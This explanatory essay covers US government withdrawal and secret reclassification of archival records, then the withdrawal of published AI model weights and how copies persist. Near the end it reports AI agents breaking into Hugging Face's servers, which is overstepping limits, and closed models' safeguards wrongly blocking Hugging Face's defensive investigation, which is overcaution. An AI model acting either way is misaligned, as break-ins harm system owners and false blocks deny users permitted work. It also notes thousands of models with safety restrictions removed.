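Public statements can still undermine an agency's refusal to say whether it has records. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit considered such a refusal by the CIA, over records about drone strikes. The President, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had all spoken publicly about American drone strikes. The court held that it "strains credulity" for the CIA to suggest it had no intelligence interest in the subject, as the Justice Department's *Connell v. CIA* (2024) recounts. According to a petition to the Supreme Court, ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), the federal appeals court in New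 York goes further and lets judges weigh any relevant evidence that the records exist. The petitioners wanted the Supreme Court to settle a conflict between the two courts, which gave them reason to overstate the difference.

### The Perroots memorandum

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet air forces in central Europe went on unusually high alert. Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, advised his commander on how to respond, and a presidential advisory board later commended him for avoiding escalation. In January 1989, when he retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, he wrote a memorandum warning that the episode could have ended in disaster. Historians disagree about how close it came. An article on History News Network cautioned that accounts of a near miss rely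 heavily on one passage in the memorandum.

The Defense Intelligence Agency could not find its own copy. It told a researcher that its directorates had kept their own historical records, which "often resulted in the loss and destruction of records", according to Unredacted's *General Leonard H. Perroots, Who Deescalated Risk of Nuclear War* (2017). State Department historians found a copy in the CIA's files. They printed a transcription in *Foreign Relations of the United States* in February 2021, after a declassification review from 2015 to 2019.

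The National Security Archive asked the CIA for the document itself that August and sued in October after receiving no substantive answer. In April 2022 the CIA released the cover letter but blacked out the whole memorandum, saying the text could reveal intelligence methods that were still in use or could be used again. The National Security Archive (2022) posted the two versions side by side, showing that the blacked-out text included an opening paragraph marked "U" for unclassified.

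The plaintiffs conceded that the exemptions might have applied if the text had never been published, but argued that the CIA had waived them. By law, the State Department must send each document it selects for the series to the originating agency for declassification review. The CIA had staff who coordinated these reviews, and the volume's preface thanked the CIA for access to its records. The plaintiffs concluded that the text could not have been published without the CIA's cooperation. They also argued that the CIA should have to explain specifically why it was still withholding the text, no matter who had published it.

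In *National Security Archive v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2022), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the CIA. He read the memorandum and classified declarations that the plaintiffs never saw, including one from a CIA officer and one from a State Department security official, and concluded that the CIA "was not properly involved in the document's disclosure". That settled the question of official acknowledgment, so he did not decide whether the printed text matched the original. He also found that the CIA had explained its reasons for continued secrecy, though only to him, and he called his own analysis "admittedly cryptic".

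The D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling in *National Security Archive v. CIA* on 7 June 2024. Writing for the court, Judge Childs (2024) reasoned that the State Department had written the preface and named the CIA as its source, so neither counted as an act of the CIA. The State Department's duty to submit documents for review did not waive the CIA's rights either. The plaintiffs had also argued that anything in the permanent public record loses its protection, a "public-domain doctrine" that the same court had described in a 1999 decision. Childs acknowledged that decision but held that the court did not recognise the doctrine as separate from official acknowledgment.

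The courts decided what the CIA had to hand over. They did not decide whether the State Department could keep the text in print, or whether the 2021 printing was a release under proper authority. The plaintiffs had asked for a review under the reclassification rules in Obama's order, but they did not argue the point on appeal, so the D.C. Circuit declined to consider it. The government could hardly have met the order's condition that the information be recoverable, since newspapers around the world had reported on the text.

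The ruling depends on whether the CIA approved the printing, and the plaintiffs could not challenge the evidence on that question. Their inference from the public record was reasonable, but the secret declarations may well have rebutted it. Perroots wrote the memorandum as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, so the State Department could have sought that agency's consent and overlooked the CIA's interest in the document. Similar referral failures put many of the withdrawn papers on the open shelves in the 1990s, but the public record does not establish whether one occurred here.

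### The deletion from the published volume

The State Department took the whole volume off its website in 2022, months before Boasberg ruled in October, and officials blamed technical problems. The volume returned in January 2025 with 15 pages on Able Archer missing and a brief note that they had been redacted. Nate Jones reported the deletion that November in *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History* for the *Washington Post*. He had worked on the case at the National Security Archive before becoming a journalist.

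The State Department told Jones that it had removed the pages because both courts had upheld withholding the information. The rulings could explain the edited version of 2025, but the volume had disappeared before either court ruled, and neither court had ordered a deletion. The National Security Archive (2025) pointed out that the 15 pages also contained two documents that were not part of the lawsuit. One was a reply in which the CIA accepted some of Perroots's concerns as legitimate. The other recorded what a former national security adviser remembered telling President Reagan about Soviet fears of war.

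The deletion did not make the text secret again. The National Security Archive posted the missing pages, which were also available on the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. TASS, the Russian state news agency, covered the deletion and repeated that the Soviet alert had included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. A former State Department official who knew about the decision told Jones that "pulling it back causes more harm than good".

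### Copies without originals

The Perroots transcription gives historians the words of the memorandum, but the original probably contains more. The plaintiffs pointed out that original documents often show which offices and people received them, as well as special security markings. The D.C. Circuit accepted that being refused this information was a real injury, so the plaintiffs had the right to sue, but they lost the case. For a warning like Perroots's, a list of recipients matters because it would show who in Washington had been told.

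Even when printed text stays in the series, readers may be unable to see the original. The republished volume still quotes a British report on Able Archer. When the National Security Archive asked the Reagan Library for the document that probably contains it, an archivist replied that the Archive would have to file a formal declassification request and join a queue of about 6,000.

Withdrawal also makes it harder for readers to check the work of historians who own photocopies. A historian normally cites a document by its collection, box and folder so that a reader can ask for the same paper. For the 1949 report on the Soviet atomic programme, Aid could give only the box where the report used to be and a note that a copy was in his "personal files". A reader who suspects that a page is missing or altered cannot compare the copy with the original and has to trust Aid. The withdrawal notices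 are too sparse to help much, and for some of the papers Aid listed, the government had withheld even the folder title.

The deleted *Foreign Relations* pages are easier to authenticate than Aid's photocopies. Several web archives saved the volume in 2021, so nobody has to rely on one researcher's copy. A *Washington Post* data reporter used the Wayback Machine's copies to compare every volume on the State Department's site with an earlier version, and found no other deletions. The archived copies prove what the State Department printed, but not that its transcription was accurate.

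### The order of the files

Archivists try to keep papers in the order used by the office that created them. A reply filed behind a letter shows who answered it, and an unsigned note may make sense only beside the memo it was attached to. Aid photocopied an untitled paper of 9 June 1951 from the State Department's file on General MacArthur's dismissal. It was numbered 352, directly after a memorandum dated the day before. Without that file and number, a historian would have much less reason to connect the two.

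The CIA's repeated reviews of the 55 State Department boxes damaged this kind of evidence. The Information Security Oversight Office found that the original order of the documents "in many of the boxes was lost", which undermined the evidence of where the papers came from and how they belonged together. Returning every paper to its box would not restore that order unless someone had recorded it. The auditors also found that the National Archives had given reviewing agencies broad access to its storage areas, which reduced its control over the records. The damage to the 55 boxes was one reason the National Archives sought more effective procedures for later re-reviews through its agreement with the CIA.

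CIA reviewers withdrew unclassified papers as decoys, which made it harder for outsiders to tell which of the withdrawn papers were sensitive. This also worsened the loss of context, because a historian would have used the unclassified papers to work out what had been going on in the office.

### The remaining case for withdrawal

The decoys addressed a real difficulty. When an agency withdraws a paper, people can infer that it still matters to the agency, which can give them some of the confirmation the agency wanted to deny them. In June 2003, the State Department's historical advisory committee discussed documents that included some already printed in *Foreign Relations*. A CIA representative said that formally reclassifying them might draw attention to them and that a simple redaction might work. The auditors made a similar point about old papers in general. A memo from 1950 may have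 no obvious connection to present-day security until an agency creates one by removing it.

How much the CIA can still protect depends on who released the text. The agency had officially disclosed the letter of May 1951 in its own database. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, it would probably have had to release the letter if asked, and it had little reason to remove another copy from a State Department file. It might have been able to refuse a request for the memorandum on leaflet balloons, because the State Department had printed that one. But few foreign readers would doubt a text printed in an official American history just because the CIA had not endorsed it.

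Being able to check a copy against the original matters more when the only copy is a private photocopy. If the document describes an intelligence method still in use, it could be worth keeping an adversary unsure whether the copy is genuine. An agency could also have good reason to withhold parts of an original that nobody has copied, such as a security marking that identifies a secret programme. It could often black out the marking and leave the rest of the page in the file, where historians could compare it with their copies.

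## Secret withdrawal and the duty to give notice

Researchers can ask the government to release a withdrawn paper, and appeal if it refuses, but first they have to know the paper exists. At the National Archives, they usually learn this from the withdrawal notice in the folder. From 2001, two classified agreements limited what those notices could include and what archivists could tell people who asked.

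### The agreements with the CIA and the Air Force

The National Archives and the CIA signed their agreement on 24 October 2001, and the public first saw it in April 2006 as the National Archives' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006). It applied whenever someone suspected that an open record contained CIA information released by mistake. The National Archives would take the records off the open shelves for 30 days while the CIA investigated. If the CIA needed longer, the two would agree on a deadline, after which the National Archives could demand an explanation and monthly progress reports. After six months without a decision, archivists would withdraw the disputed documents and return the rest of the files to the shelves.

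CIA reviewers had to write a justification on the tab they attached to each document, where no researcher would see it. The notice in the public folder could not mention the CIA or give any reason, and archivists could not use the standard phrase "intelligence document". A researcher who asked for the document dealt only with the National Archives, which consulted the CIA and replied as its "surrogate". The stated aim was to handle mistaken releases in a way that "will not draw unnecessary public attention to the steps taken".

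The Air Force agreement of March 2002, released under the same title as the National Archives' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006), followed the CIA's model but also kept the search secret from most archivists. The National Archives promised not to disclose "the true reason" for the reviewers' presence, even to its own staff, unless they had a "validated need-to-know". If its leaders had to explain the reviewers, they were to say that the Air Force had assigned extra staff "to ensure appropriate implementation" of the President's order on declassification. The reviewers were applying the order by closing some old records, so this explanation was literally defensible, but most listeners would have assumed that the Air Force was helping to open records.

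The released text is heavily blacked out, and the deletions apparently hide other intelligence bodies, according to the National Security Archive's *Secret Agreement Reveals Covert Program to Hide Reclassification from Public* (2006). William Burr, a historian there, guessed that the search concerned the work of the National Security Agency, the U-2 spy plane or an earlier programme of reconnaissance balloons. The Air Force hired the contractor Raytheon to carry out the search with a team of at least 20 people.

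Clinton's order gave this secrecy some legal support, because it let an agency hide its connection with another agency's record if the connection was classified. Naming the CIA on a notice in an Air Force file could reveal that the two had run a programme together. That reasoning fits the Air Force's search, which was initially about secret methods of collecting intelligence. But the CIA agreement applied the same secrecy to every paper the CIA withdrew, whether or not its interest in the paper was classified.

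### Labels, dates and decoys

Aid wrote that from October 2001 each box chosen for security review carried a label citing the National Archives' directive on "records of concern", a separate effort to keep useful information from terrorists. A researcher who saw the label a few weeks after September 11 would naturally have connected the closed box with terrorism, even if it held State Department memos from 1950. Aid called the labels a subterfuge. The auditors did not discuss them, so the claim rests on his account.

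The misleading dates on the withdrawal notices had a more innocent cause, delays in processing boxes. But if the notices had also named the reviewing agency and given a reason for the withdrawal, a reader could have asked when the agency made its decision.

The CIA deliberately withdrew records as decoys. In its first pass through the 55 State Department boxes, it withheld about 500 papers that its own officials had proposed to release in full (32 percent of the papers withheld in that pass). It then withdrew about 1,570 unclassified papers. On these figures, some 2,000 of the 3,147 withdrawn records contained nothing that the CIA itself considered secret.

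Decoys keep an observer from telling which gaps matter. If reviewers remove only the sensitive pages, each notice marks a secret. Removing harmless pages too makes a notice much weaker evidence of one. Closing all 55 boxes, as the CIA had considered, would have hidden the sensitive papers even better, but it would have kept historians from reading anything in them.

The President's order allowed officials to classify information only if its release could damage national security. The CIA might have argued that harmless papers can be revealing in combination, and the present rules do allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts for that reason. But those rules cover what papers reveal when read together, whereas the CIA withdrew the decoys to hide what readers might infer from the absence of other papers.

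The Information Security Oversight Office found that the decoys had also misled the National Archives, which assumed that every marked paper contained classified information. Researchers then requested some of the decoys under the Freedom of Information Act, and by April 2006 most of those requests had been pending for up to four years. The office was still checking whether officials had refused any of these requests on national security grounds even though the papers contained no secrets.

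Secret withdrawal can also draw attention to itself, because removing more papers leaves a more obvious gap in the file. Aid found the MacArthur file almost empty, which was bound to interest a historian more than a single missing page would.

### Whether a notice exposes the secret

The argument for secrecy is that a notice can show people who already hold copies which ones matter. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has copied thousands of pages at College Park. If a notice gives the date and title of one memorandum and names the CIA as the agency that withdrew it, the service can work out which page to study. A vaguer notice would help it less, and silence would not help it at all. An agency that has just discovered a real secret on the open shelves therefore has a reason to say as little as possible.

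The auditors replied that removing a record can itself draw attention to it, so an agency should first consider whether to leave it in place. A page that nobody has noticed for ten years may stay unnoticed if it is left in its folder. The National Archives had made this point during the re-reviews, but several agencies ignored it.

Leaving a record in place is also risky, because a future reader may recognise what earlier readers missed. Which risk is greater depends on how many people have copied the record. If nobody has, removal works, and a fairly precise notice reveals little because nobody can look the record up. If many people have, removal achieves little with or without a notice. Keeping the removal secret is most useful when a few people hold copies they have not understood. The agencies did not usually try to find out which case applied.

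The argument is also a much stronger reason to hide which records were withdrawn than to hide the whole programme. A public statement that reviewers had withdrawn 4,000 records at College Park would not have directed anyone to a particular page. The Energy Department was this open about its search for nuclear weapons information. Congress had authorised the search in a public law, and the department published periodic reports on how many pages it had removed. The auditors recommended those reports as a useful example, although the reports left out most of the records that the department had flagged for other agencies. The Air Force may have had better reasons than the Energy Department for hiding the subject of its search, but it could still have published a total.

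Secret withdrawal also protects information only while it stays secret. This programme was discovered when the historian Matthew Aid compared old photocopies with the folders they had come from. Newspapers then reported the withdrawals, and anyone could read Aid's copies online. Routine papers about maps and leaflet balloons probably had more readers in that week than in their previous decades in the archives.

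The damage to trust is harder to measure, and the evidence for it is mostly what people said. Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive accused the National Archives of having "aided and abetted" an operation "to white-out the nation's history". When asked about the Air Force agreement at the March 2006 hearing, Allen Weinstein, the Archivist, could say only that it was classified. A month later he told historians that the criticism was "absolutely fair", according to FAS's *NARA Releases Second Memo on Document Reclassification*.

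The suspicion was reasonable because a notice that gives no reason looks the same whether the missing paper would expose an informant or embarrass an official. The auditors thought more openness could dispel the impression that agencies were hiding embarrassments or trying to "rewrite history". They also found that the notices gave so little information that researchers could hardly decide whether a missing paper was worth requesting.

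Secrecy also left the National Archives' own staff and leaders badly informed about the withdrawals. Under the Air Force agreement, archivists could give researchers false answers in good faith because nobody had told them the truth. In 2006, officials initially indicated that there was only one classified agreement. Weinstein learned of the second on 13 April, about a month after he had testified to Congress. His staff had thought of the CIA agreement as a general procedure and the Air Force agreement as part of a particular search. Until the audit, nobody at the National Archives had systematically tracked the withdrawals, so its leaders did not know how many there had been.

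### Why the National Archives signed

The National Archives' *Background on NARA Classified MOUs* gave three reasons for signing, which were to make reviewers handle the records properly, to shorten delays for researchers and to keep the number of withdrawals down. The need for the first had become clear when the CIA disordered the 55 boxes. Early in 2001 the National Archives sent the CIA an unclassified draft, which the CIA revised and then classified. The National Archives had no power to declassify the result, but decided that having written procedures was worth accepting the secrecy.

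Michael Kurtz, who signed both agreements, gave a similar explanation in an interview excerpted in the Chronicle of Higher Education's *How the National Archives Struck a Secret Deal on Documents*. He said archivists had worried about the CIA's handling of records since about 2000. The agreement with the CIA therefore began as an attempt to protect the files, well before September 11, 2001, although the two sides signed it six weeks after the attacks.

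The texts support the first reason best. They provide for training in how to handle archival records, and the CIA agreement let archivists send careless reviewers back for more training. The second reason is only partly convincing. Both agreements set a goal of finishing reviews within 30 days, but the released texts don't limit how long the National Archives could take to process a box afterwards. In April 2006, 419 boxes that the Air Force had reviewed were still waiting for archivists. The third reason has the least support, because the CIA agreement gave the National Archives no way to dispute a withdrawal.

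The National Archives also said that by avoiding "researcher complaints" it had meant completing reviews quickly. This is plausible, because the phrase refers to records being off the shelves for long periods. But the CIA agreement also mentioned avoiding "public notice", which has nothing to do with speed. The National Archives pointed out that its staff had discussed the re-reviews at a State Department advisory committee meeting in June 2003 and that the minutes were public, though few researchers would have thought to look there. It also confirmed the programme when Aid asked in January 2006.

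When Weinstein released the CIA agreement on 17 April 2006, he called classified agreements "the antithesis of our reason for being" and said, "There can never be a classified aspect to our mission." Agencies could still classify their requests to the National Archives, but the Archives would be as open as possible about its responses. When records were withdrawn, the public would always "know when it occurs and how many records are affected", but he did not promise that it would always learn what the records were.

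The next known agreement with the CIA was unclassified. The National Archives' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2008) set out how the two agencies would review CIA information in archival records. Aftergood (2008), in *Stage Set for Transfer of CIA Records to National Archives*, reported that the CIA's director and the Archivist had signed it that April, and that officials expected it to bring many CIA records at least 50 years old into the National Archives.

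### The rules on notice

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Interim Guidelines*, attached to the audit in April 2006, replaced the secret arrangements with a fixed procedure. It covered both reclassification and the correction of mistaken releases:

1. The agency sends the National Archives a written request, unclassified as far as possible, that identifies the records and how long it needs to review them. The review should normally take no more than 30 days.
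2. The National Archives closes the records and tells any researcher who asks for them that they are under review. No record may stay closed in this way for more than 180 days.
3. To withdraw a record formally, a senior official must find in writing that continued access would "seriously and demonstrably damage national security" and that withdrawal would significantly reduce the damage. The official must consider whether withdrawal would draw undue attention to the information.
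4. Where practical, the agency blacks out passages instead of withdrawing the whole record. The notice must identify the record and the reason for its withdrawal as precisely as practicable.
5. If the National Archives or another affected agency disagrees, it can take the dispute to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which also hears appeals over declassification. The record stays closed in the meantime.
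6. The Information Security Oversight Office audits every withdrawal and publishes the numbers at least once a year.

The third step answers the attention argument by requiring officials to consider it before they withdraw a record. If they cite the danger of drawing attention as a reason for secrecy, they must also consider it as a reason to leave the record alone.

In October 2006 Weinstein issued instructions for cases in which archivists find a doubtful record. *Handling of Publicly Available Records Withdrawn for Classification Purposes* (National Archives, 2006) gave the agency concerned 30 days to respond, after which the National Archives could reopen the record. The notice had to give the date of withdrawal. The instructions also required a public report every quarter, even if nobody had withdrawn anything, so researchers could distinguish a quarter without withdrawals from one in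 which withdrawals went unreported. But the reports had to name the responsible agencies only "to the extent allowable", so some agencies' involvement could still be kept secret.

The interim guidelines were still awaiting formal adoption in August 2009. The regulation that replaced them has weaker notice requirements. *Classification prohibitions and limitations*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), still requires agencies to tell the Archivist in writing what information is classified and on what authority. But it contains no 30-day or 180-day limit on reviews and does not require the withdrawal notice to give a reason. The National Archives' own regulation on declassification does not include these provisions either.

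Information can be reclassified only if the government can recover it "without bringing undue attention" to it, and the present regulation also explains what that means. The government must know who most of the holders are and be able to reach them, and the information must not be likely to spread further. If the information was in an archive, officials must consider how long it was available, how much people used it and whether anyone copied or publicised it. If it was online, they must consider how many times people accessed it and in what form.

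Disputes now go to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office instead of the appeals panel, and either the Archivist or the agency head may then appeal to the President, according to the eCFR's *Declassification of National Security Information* (2011). The director should normally decide disputes over proposed reclassifications within 30 days. These appeals are for officials, but a researcher can request a declassification review of the withdrawn record. The request must describe the record well enough for archivists to find it, which is difficult if the notice is uninformative.

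The same regulation sets out the work of the National Declassification Center, part of the National Archives, which grew out of a proposal in the 2006 audit. The audit found that most of the re-reviews happened because agencies had failed to recognise one another's information. The centre gets agencies to exchange detailed declassification guides, trains reviewers to common standards and has an interagency team check samples of their work. It also runs the referral system, under which an agency has a year from formal notice to review its information in another agency's record. If it misses the deadline, the information is automatically declassified unless the agency has properly exempted it.

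That deadline stops agencies from delaying a release by not answering, but it does not help if a reviewer misses another agency's interest. Information that nobody has identified and referred is not automatically declassified, so releasing it by mistake could still lead to a withdrawal. When the National Archives finds such information, the agency with the interest again has up to a year to review it.

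### Withdrawals reported since 2006

The National Archives reports withdrawals by federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. From April 2006 to September 2025, it reported withdrawals of 55 records and 1,646 pages.

| Fiscal year | Agencies responsible | Records | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, from late April | CIA; National Security Council, National Security Agency and State Department jointly | 4 | 6 |
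| 2007 | Air Force, Energy Department | 3 | 9 |
| 2008 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | Navy | 3 | 172 |
| 2010–2013 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2014 | CIA | 20 | 81 |
| 2015 | Energy Department | 7 | 410 |
| 2016 | Energy Department | 18 | 968 |
| 2017–2025 | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **55** | **1,646** |

The National Archives' *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* lists four records, all at the Johnson and Carter presidential libraries. The Energy Department accounts for 84 percent of the pages in the table. In 2014 the CIA withdrew one of its 20 records completely and had passages blacked out in the other 19. The last reported withdrawal was on 1 October 2015. The National Archives' *FY 2025 Report of Records Withdrawn From Public Access* lists "none" for every quarter. The table does not cover fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025.

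Agencies withdrew about 3,600 records a year before the audit and have withdrawn fewer than three a year since. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because the Air Force had nearly finished its search by 2006. But it had found 200 more boxes of concern, which it could not review until the moratorium ended. It had withdrawn about 15 records from each box already searched, and the same rate would have meant some 3,000 more. The reports show two Air Force withdrawals after the moratorium, of one page each. This suggests that the new rules reduced withdrawals, though the older figures included many records that reviewers had only flagged for another agency, and those no longer count until someone formally withdraws them.

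The reports cover only formal withdrawals for classification reasons. They omit records under temporary review and records that the National Archives closes for personal privacy, arms export controls or fear of helping terrorists. The Atomic Energy Act, which protects nuclear weapons data, is separate from the executive order and regulation that the reports cite, although the reports do include some Energy Department withdrawals.

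The counts also cover only the National Archives' own holdings. They show no withdrawals for fiscal 2025, although in January 2025 the State Department republished its volume on the Reagan years without the 15 pages on Able Archer. The reporting rule did not apply because the pages were deleted from a government website, and it would not have applied when the CIA removed pages from its own database in 2003. The reports give numbers, dates and places but no titles, so a researcher who learns that an agency withdrew a record at College Park still has to find the folder it came from.

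The reports also do not count records that return to the shelves. The clearest figure still comes from the Kennedy Library, where 423 of 816 records had been reopened in whole or in part by April 2006. The CIA and the Air Force gave only forecasts, and there is no comparable count for the other 24,499 records in the audit's total.

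## What happens when published model weights are withdrawn

AI developers also sometimes withdraw a published model by deleting its weights from its official page. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, once weights are available for public download, no one can carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". This is true of any model that many people have downloaded, but less certain for one that few people have downloaded. Even with a popular model, the developer keeps some control after release.

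### What a developer can still stop

Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They send requests to a company that runs the model on its own servers, and that company can cut off all its customers at once. GitHub (2026) did this on 30 July 2026, when it retired GitHub Models, a service that gave customers access to a catalogue of AI models. It gave about a month's notice, then ended access even for customers who were still using the service. GitHub closed the whole service rather than withdrawing particular models, and anyone who had downloaded a model's weights could still run them.

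The developer can also delete the official download, and Hugging Face, a website where developers often publish weights, can remove files too. The *International AI Safety Report* describes such removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still get a copy if someone has saved the file or posted it elsewhere. Taking a paper record off the shelf has much the same effect.

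Deleting a model also ends its updates. A company can fix a fault for every user at once if the model runs only on its own servers, but it can't make people who downloaded the weights install a corrected version. If it deletes the model, they keep the faulty version and no longer have an official place to look for a better one. A developer worried about a fault may therefore do more good by publishing a corrected version than by deleting the old one.

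The developer's legal control depends on the terms of the licence. The MIT License, which Microsoft uses for several of its models, lets people use, modify and redistribute the files, and it has no expiry date. A developer can release its next model on stricter terms, but people who already have a copy of the earlier one can still pass it on under the MIT License.

Stricter terms work best against large companies. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3. Graham and Xu explain in *Kimi's Tightrope* that a company with annual revenue above $20 million must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to the model, while companies and researchers may use it internally without paying. Moonshot could sue a cloud company that ignored this rule, but it would struggle to find out about someone breaking the rules on a private server.

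A developer can also refuse to let others use its name, but a copied model works without it. One third-party page offers an image model that Guo, Luo and colleagues built at Microsoft and describe in *Lens*. The page's operator says that the weights are unmodified and that Microsoft has not endorsed or sponsored it.

### VibeVoice and other withdrawn models

Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that turns a script into speech, on 25 August 2025. It could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers and imitate a voice from a short recording. The weights were on Hugging Face and intended only for research, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's VibeVoice is a new AI podcast model*. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. The notice is now on the project's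 GitHub page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025).

That notice is a later version. In the original, preserved in a copy of the project, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could hardly have met that condition, because people were running the model on their own computers. In the later version, Microsoft makes no promise about future use, which is more realistic.

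The withdrawal was also partial. VibeVoice came in two sizes. Microsoft removed the larger one (17.6 gigabytes) from Hugging Face and the code for running both from GitHub, but it continued to link to the weights of the smaller one. It also continued to publish speech technology, later adding a speech-recognition model and a small real-time speech model to the same project.

The larger model survived because somebody had saved a copy before Microsoft removed it. The software maker AEmotion Studio now offers the weights in a collection that its *VibeVoice* page calls a "mirror", a copy of files first published elsewhere. It took them from a copy that another user had uploaded on 4 September 2025, and it dates Microsoft's removal to the following day. Other community notes put the removal before the backup. On either account, the larger model was officially available for only about ten days.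 Volunteers had also kept the missing code.

AEmotion Studio made its mirror so that its own software could fetch every version of VibeVoice from one location instead of several. It doesn't present the mirror as a protest. Copies can spread for practical reasons like this, so a developer who hopes that people will respect a withdrawal also has to account for users who simply find a copy convenient.

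Others went on to make new versions. About a year after the removal, Hugging Face still hosted *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which a contributor had converted for a widely used software library. In *No Vibevoice 7B ggufs?*, a user called detemasinton asked for a compressed version because the full model needed more memory than their graphics card had, and another user made and posted one.

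AEmotion Studio's page repeats Microsoft's list of safeguards, which includes a spoken disclaimer, an inaudible watermark and a request log for detecting abuse. The page claims that all of these are built into the weights. The log can't be, because the weights are a file of numbers and don't record who uses them. Microsoft could log requests to a server it ran, but not requests to a copy someone ran at home.

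In 2024 Microsoft withdrew another model, WizardLM-2, even faster. It removed the files within hours of launch because the developers had not tested the model for toxicity (abusive or offensive output). The developers confirmed the removal on X, but several users had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. The launch had attracted a lot of publicity, which probably explains why users copied the model so quickly.

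A third case is less certain. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, published on an anonymous website in July 2026, reported that Microsoft had taken down its Mage-Flow image models without warning and that the official pages now returned errors. It gave no reason, and Microsoft has not clearly confirmed the removal. If the report is right, the model had already spread beyond Microsoft's account, because Comfy-Org, which makes a popular image-generation program, had posted a repackaged version, *Mage-Flow*.

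These cases show that a model can stay in circulation after it is withdrawn, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because people write about the withdrawal of popular models, which are also the ones people copy.

### Why a copied model is better than a photocopy

A photocopied memo is hard to authenticate without the original, but anyone with a copy of a model can test it by running it. If a copy of VibeVoice produces convincing speech, the user has what they wanted, whether or not Microsoft acknowledges the file.

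People who kept a copy of withdrawn weights can often prove that it is genuine by using a checksum, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. In practice, changing any part of the file changes the string, so if a copy's checksum matches one taken from the original, the two files are identical. The test works however many times the file has been copied, whereas each photocopy of a photocopy is a little worse.

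The test works only if someone recorded the checksum before the developer deleted the original, and if users get that checksum from someone they trust, because a dishonest host could publish a checksum for its own altered file. It also fails for converted or compressed versions, since these are different files from the original. Anyone who downloads the compressed VibeVoice has to trust the person who compressed it.

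A matching checksum for the weights also does not verify the other files that come with them. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and hides personal information in text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), someone soon posted an imitation on Hugging Face with a nearly identical description. Its instructions told users to run a script that, on Windows computers, installed software for stealing passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. Checking the weights would not have protected anyone who ran the script.

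Hugging Face disabled the imitation, but researchers found six more pages with a similar script. OpenAI's real page stayed up, so a careful user could compare the imitation with it. When a developer deletes a model, users can no longer make that comparison and have to choose among strangers' copies. A withdrawal meant to make people safer can therefore expose those who still want the model to malicious copies.

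### Models built from other models

People who have a model's weights can adjust them to make another model, and the new model usually contains everything it needs to run. Microsoft built the smaller VibeVoice model on Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba deleted Qwen2.5, that VibeVoice model would still work. Some people publish only a small file of changes, called an adapter, which is useless without the original model. Deleting the original would make an adapter unusable only if no copy of the original survived.

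Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told CBS News that once someone has the weights, safeguards "can be bypassed" and are effectively meaningless (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safety restrictions removed. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others stayed up. A platform that removes models one at a time, after someone complains, will probably always lag behind the people who make new ones.

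The same permanence can also help defenders, because during an emergency no developer can take away a copy they already have. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. It used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. In a letter that month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They opposed banning open weights but acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

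### Models that may really disappear

The best available evidence on disappearing models comes from *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), a study of how developers name and number new versions of their models. When the researchers revisited the 52,227 model pages they had collected, 95 (about 0.2 percent) were no longer accessible. They took this as a sign that releases can be "relatively brittle", since a program that fetches a model from a missing page will stop working.

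A loss of 0.2 percent is small, and it overstates the number of deletions if some owners only renamed their pages. The study did not try to determine whether any of the 95 models vanished for good. That would require searching for copies on other sites and on private computers, and searching private computers is impossible. The missing pages that the researchers named include "gemma-54" and "gemma-55", which look like numbered experiments by one user, and it is plausible that nobody kept copies of them.

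Developers can sometimes recall the published weights of an obscure model, despite the claim that this is impossible. Deleting the file is a complete recall if nobody has downloaded it, and may become one if the only three people who did clear their disks. But the developer can't be sure, because download counts don't show who kept the file and people can fake them. The imitation Privacy Filter had about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, and its creators are suspected of inflating the figure to make the page look trustworthy.

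This exception is little help to a developer who fears misuse. A model that people could use to cause harm is more likely than a failed experiment to attract attention and be copied, so deletion is less likely to remove every copy of it.

Size could become a more important limit. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, about 90 times as much as the larger VibeVoice model. A collector could store it cheaply on an ordinary hard drive, but running it takes a server with many specialised processors, as Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* explains. Most people will use Kimi K3 through a cloud company. If Moonshot withdrew the model and its agreements with those companies let it end their permission to offer it, most users could lose access even though the files survived.

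This would be the closest a developer could come to recalling a widely copied model. It would depend on companies obeying the licence, and it would not affect an organisation with its own servers. Governments could apply pressure in the same way. Graham and Xu argue that Moonshot's commercial agreements make it easier to regulate, at a time when American officials are debating how to discourage the use of Chinese models.

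### Recall under the EU AI Act

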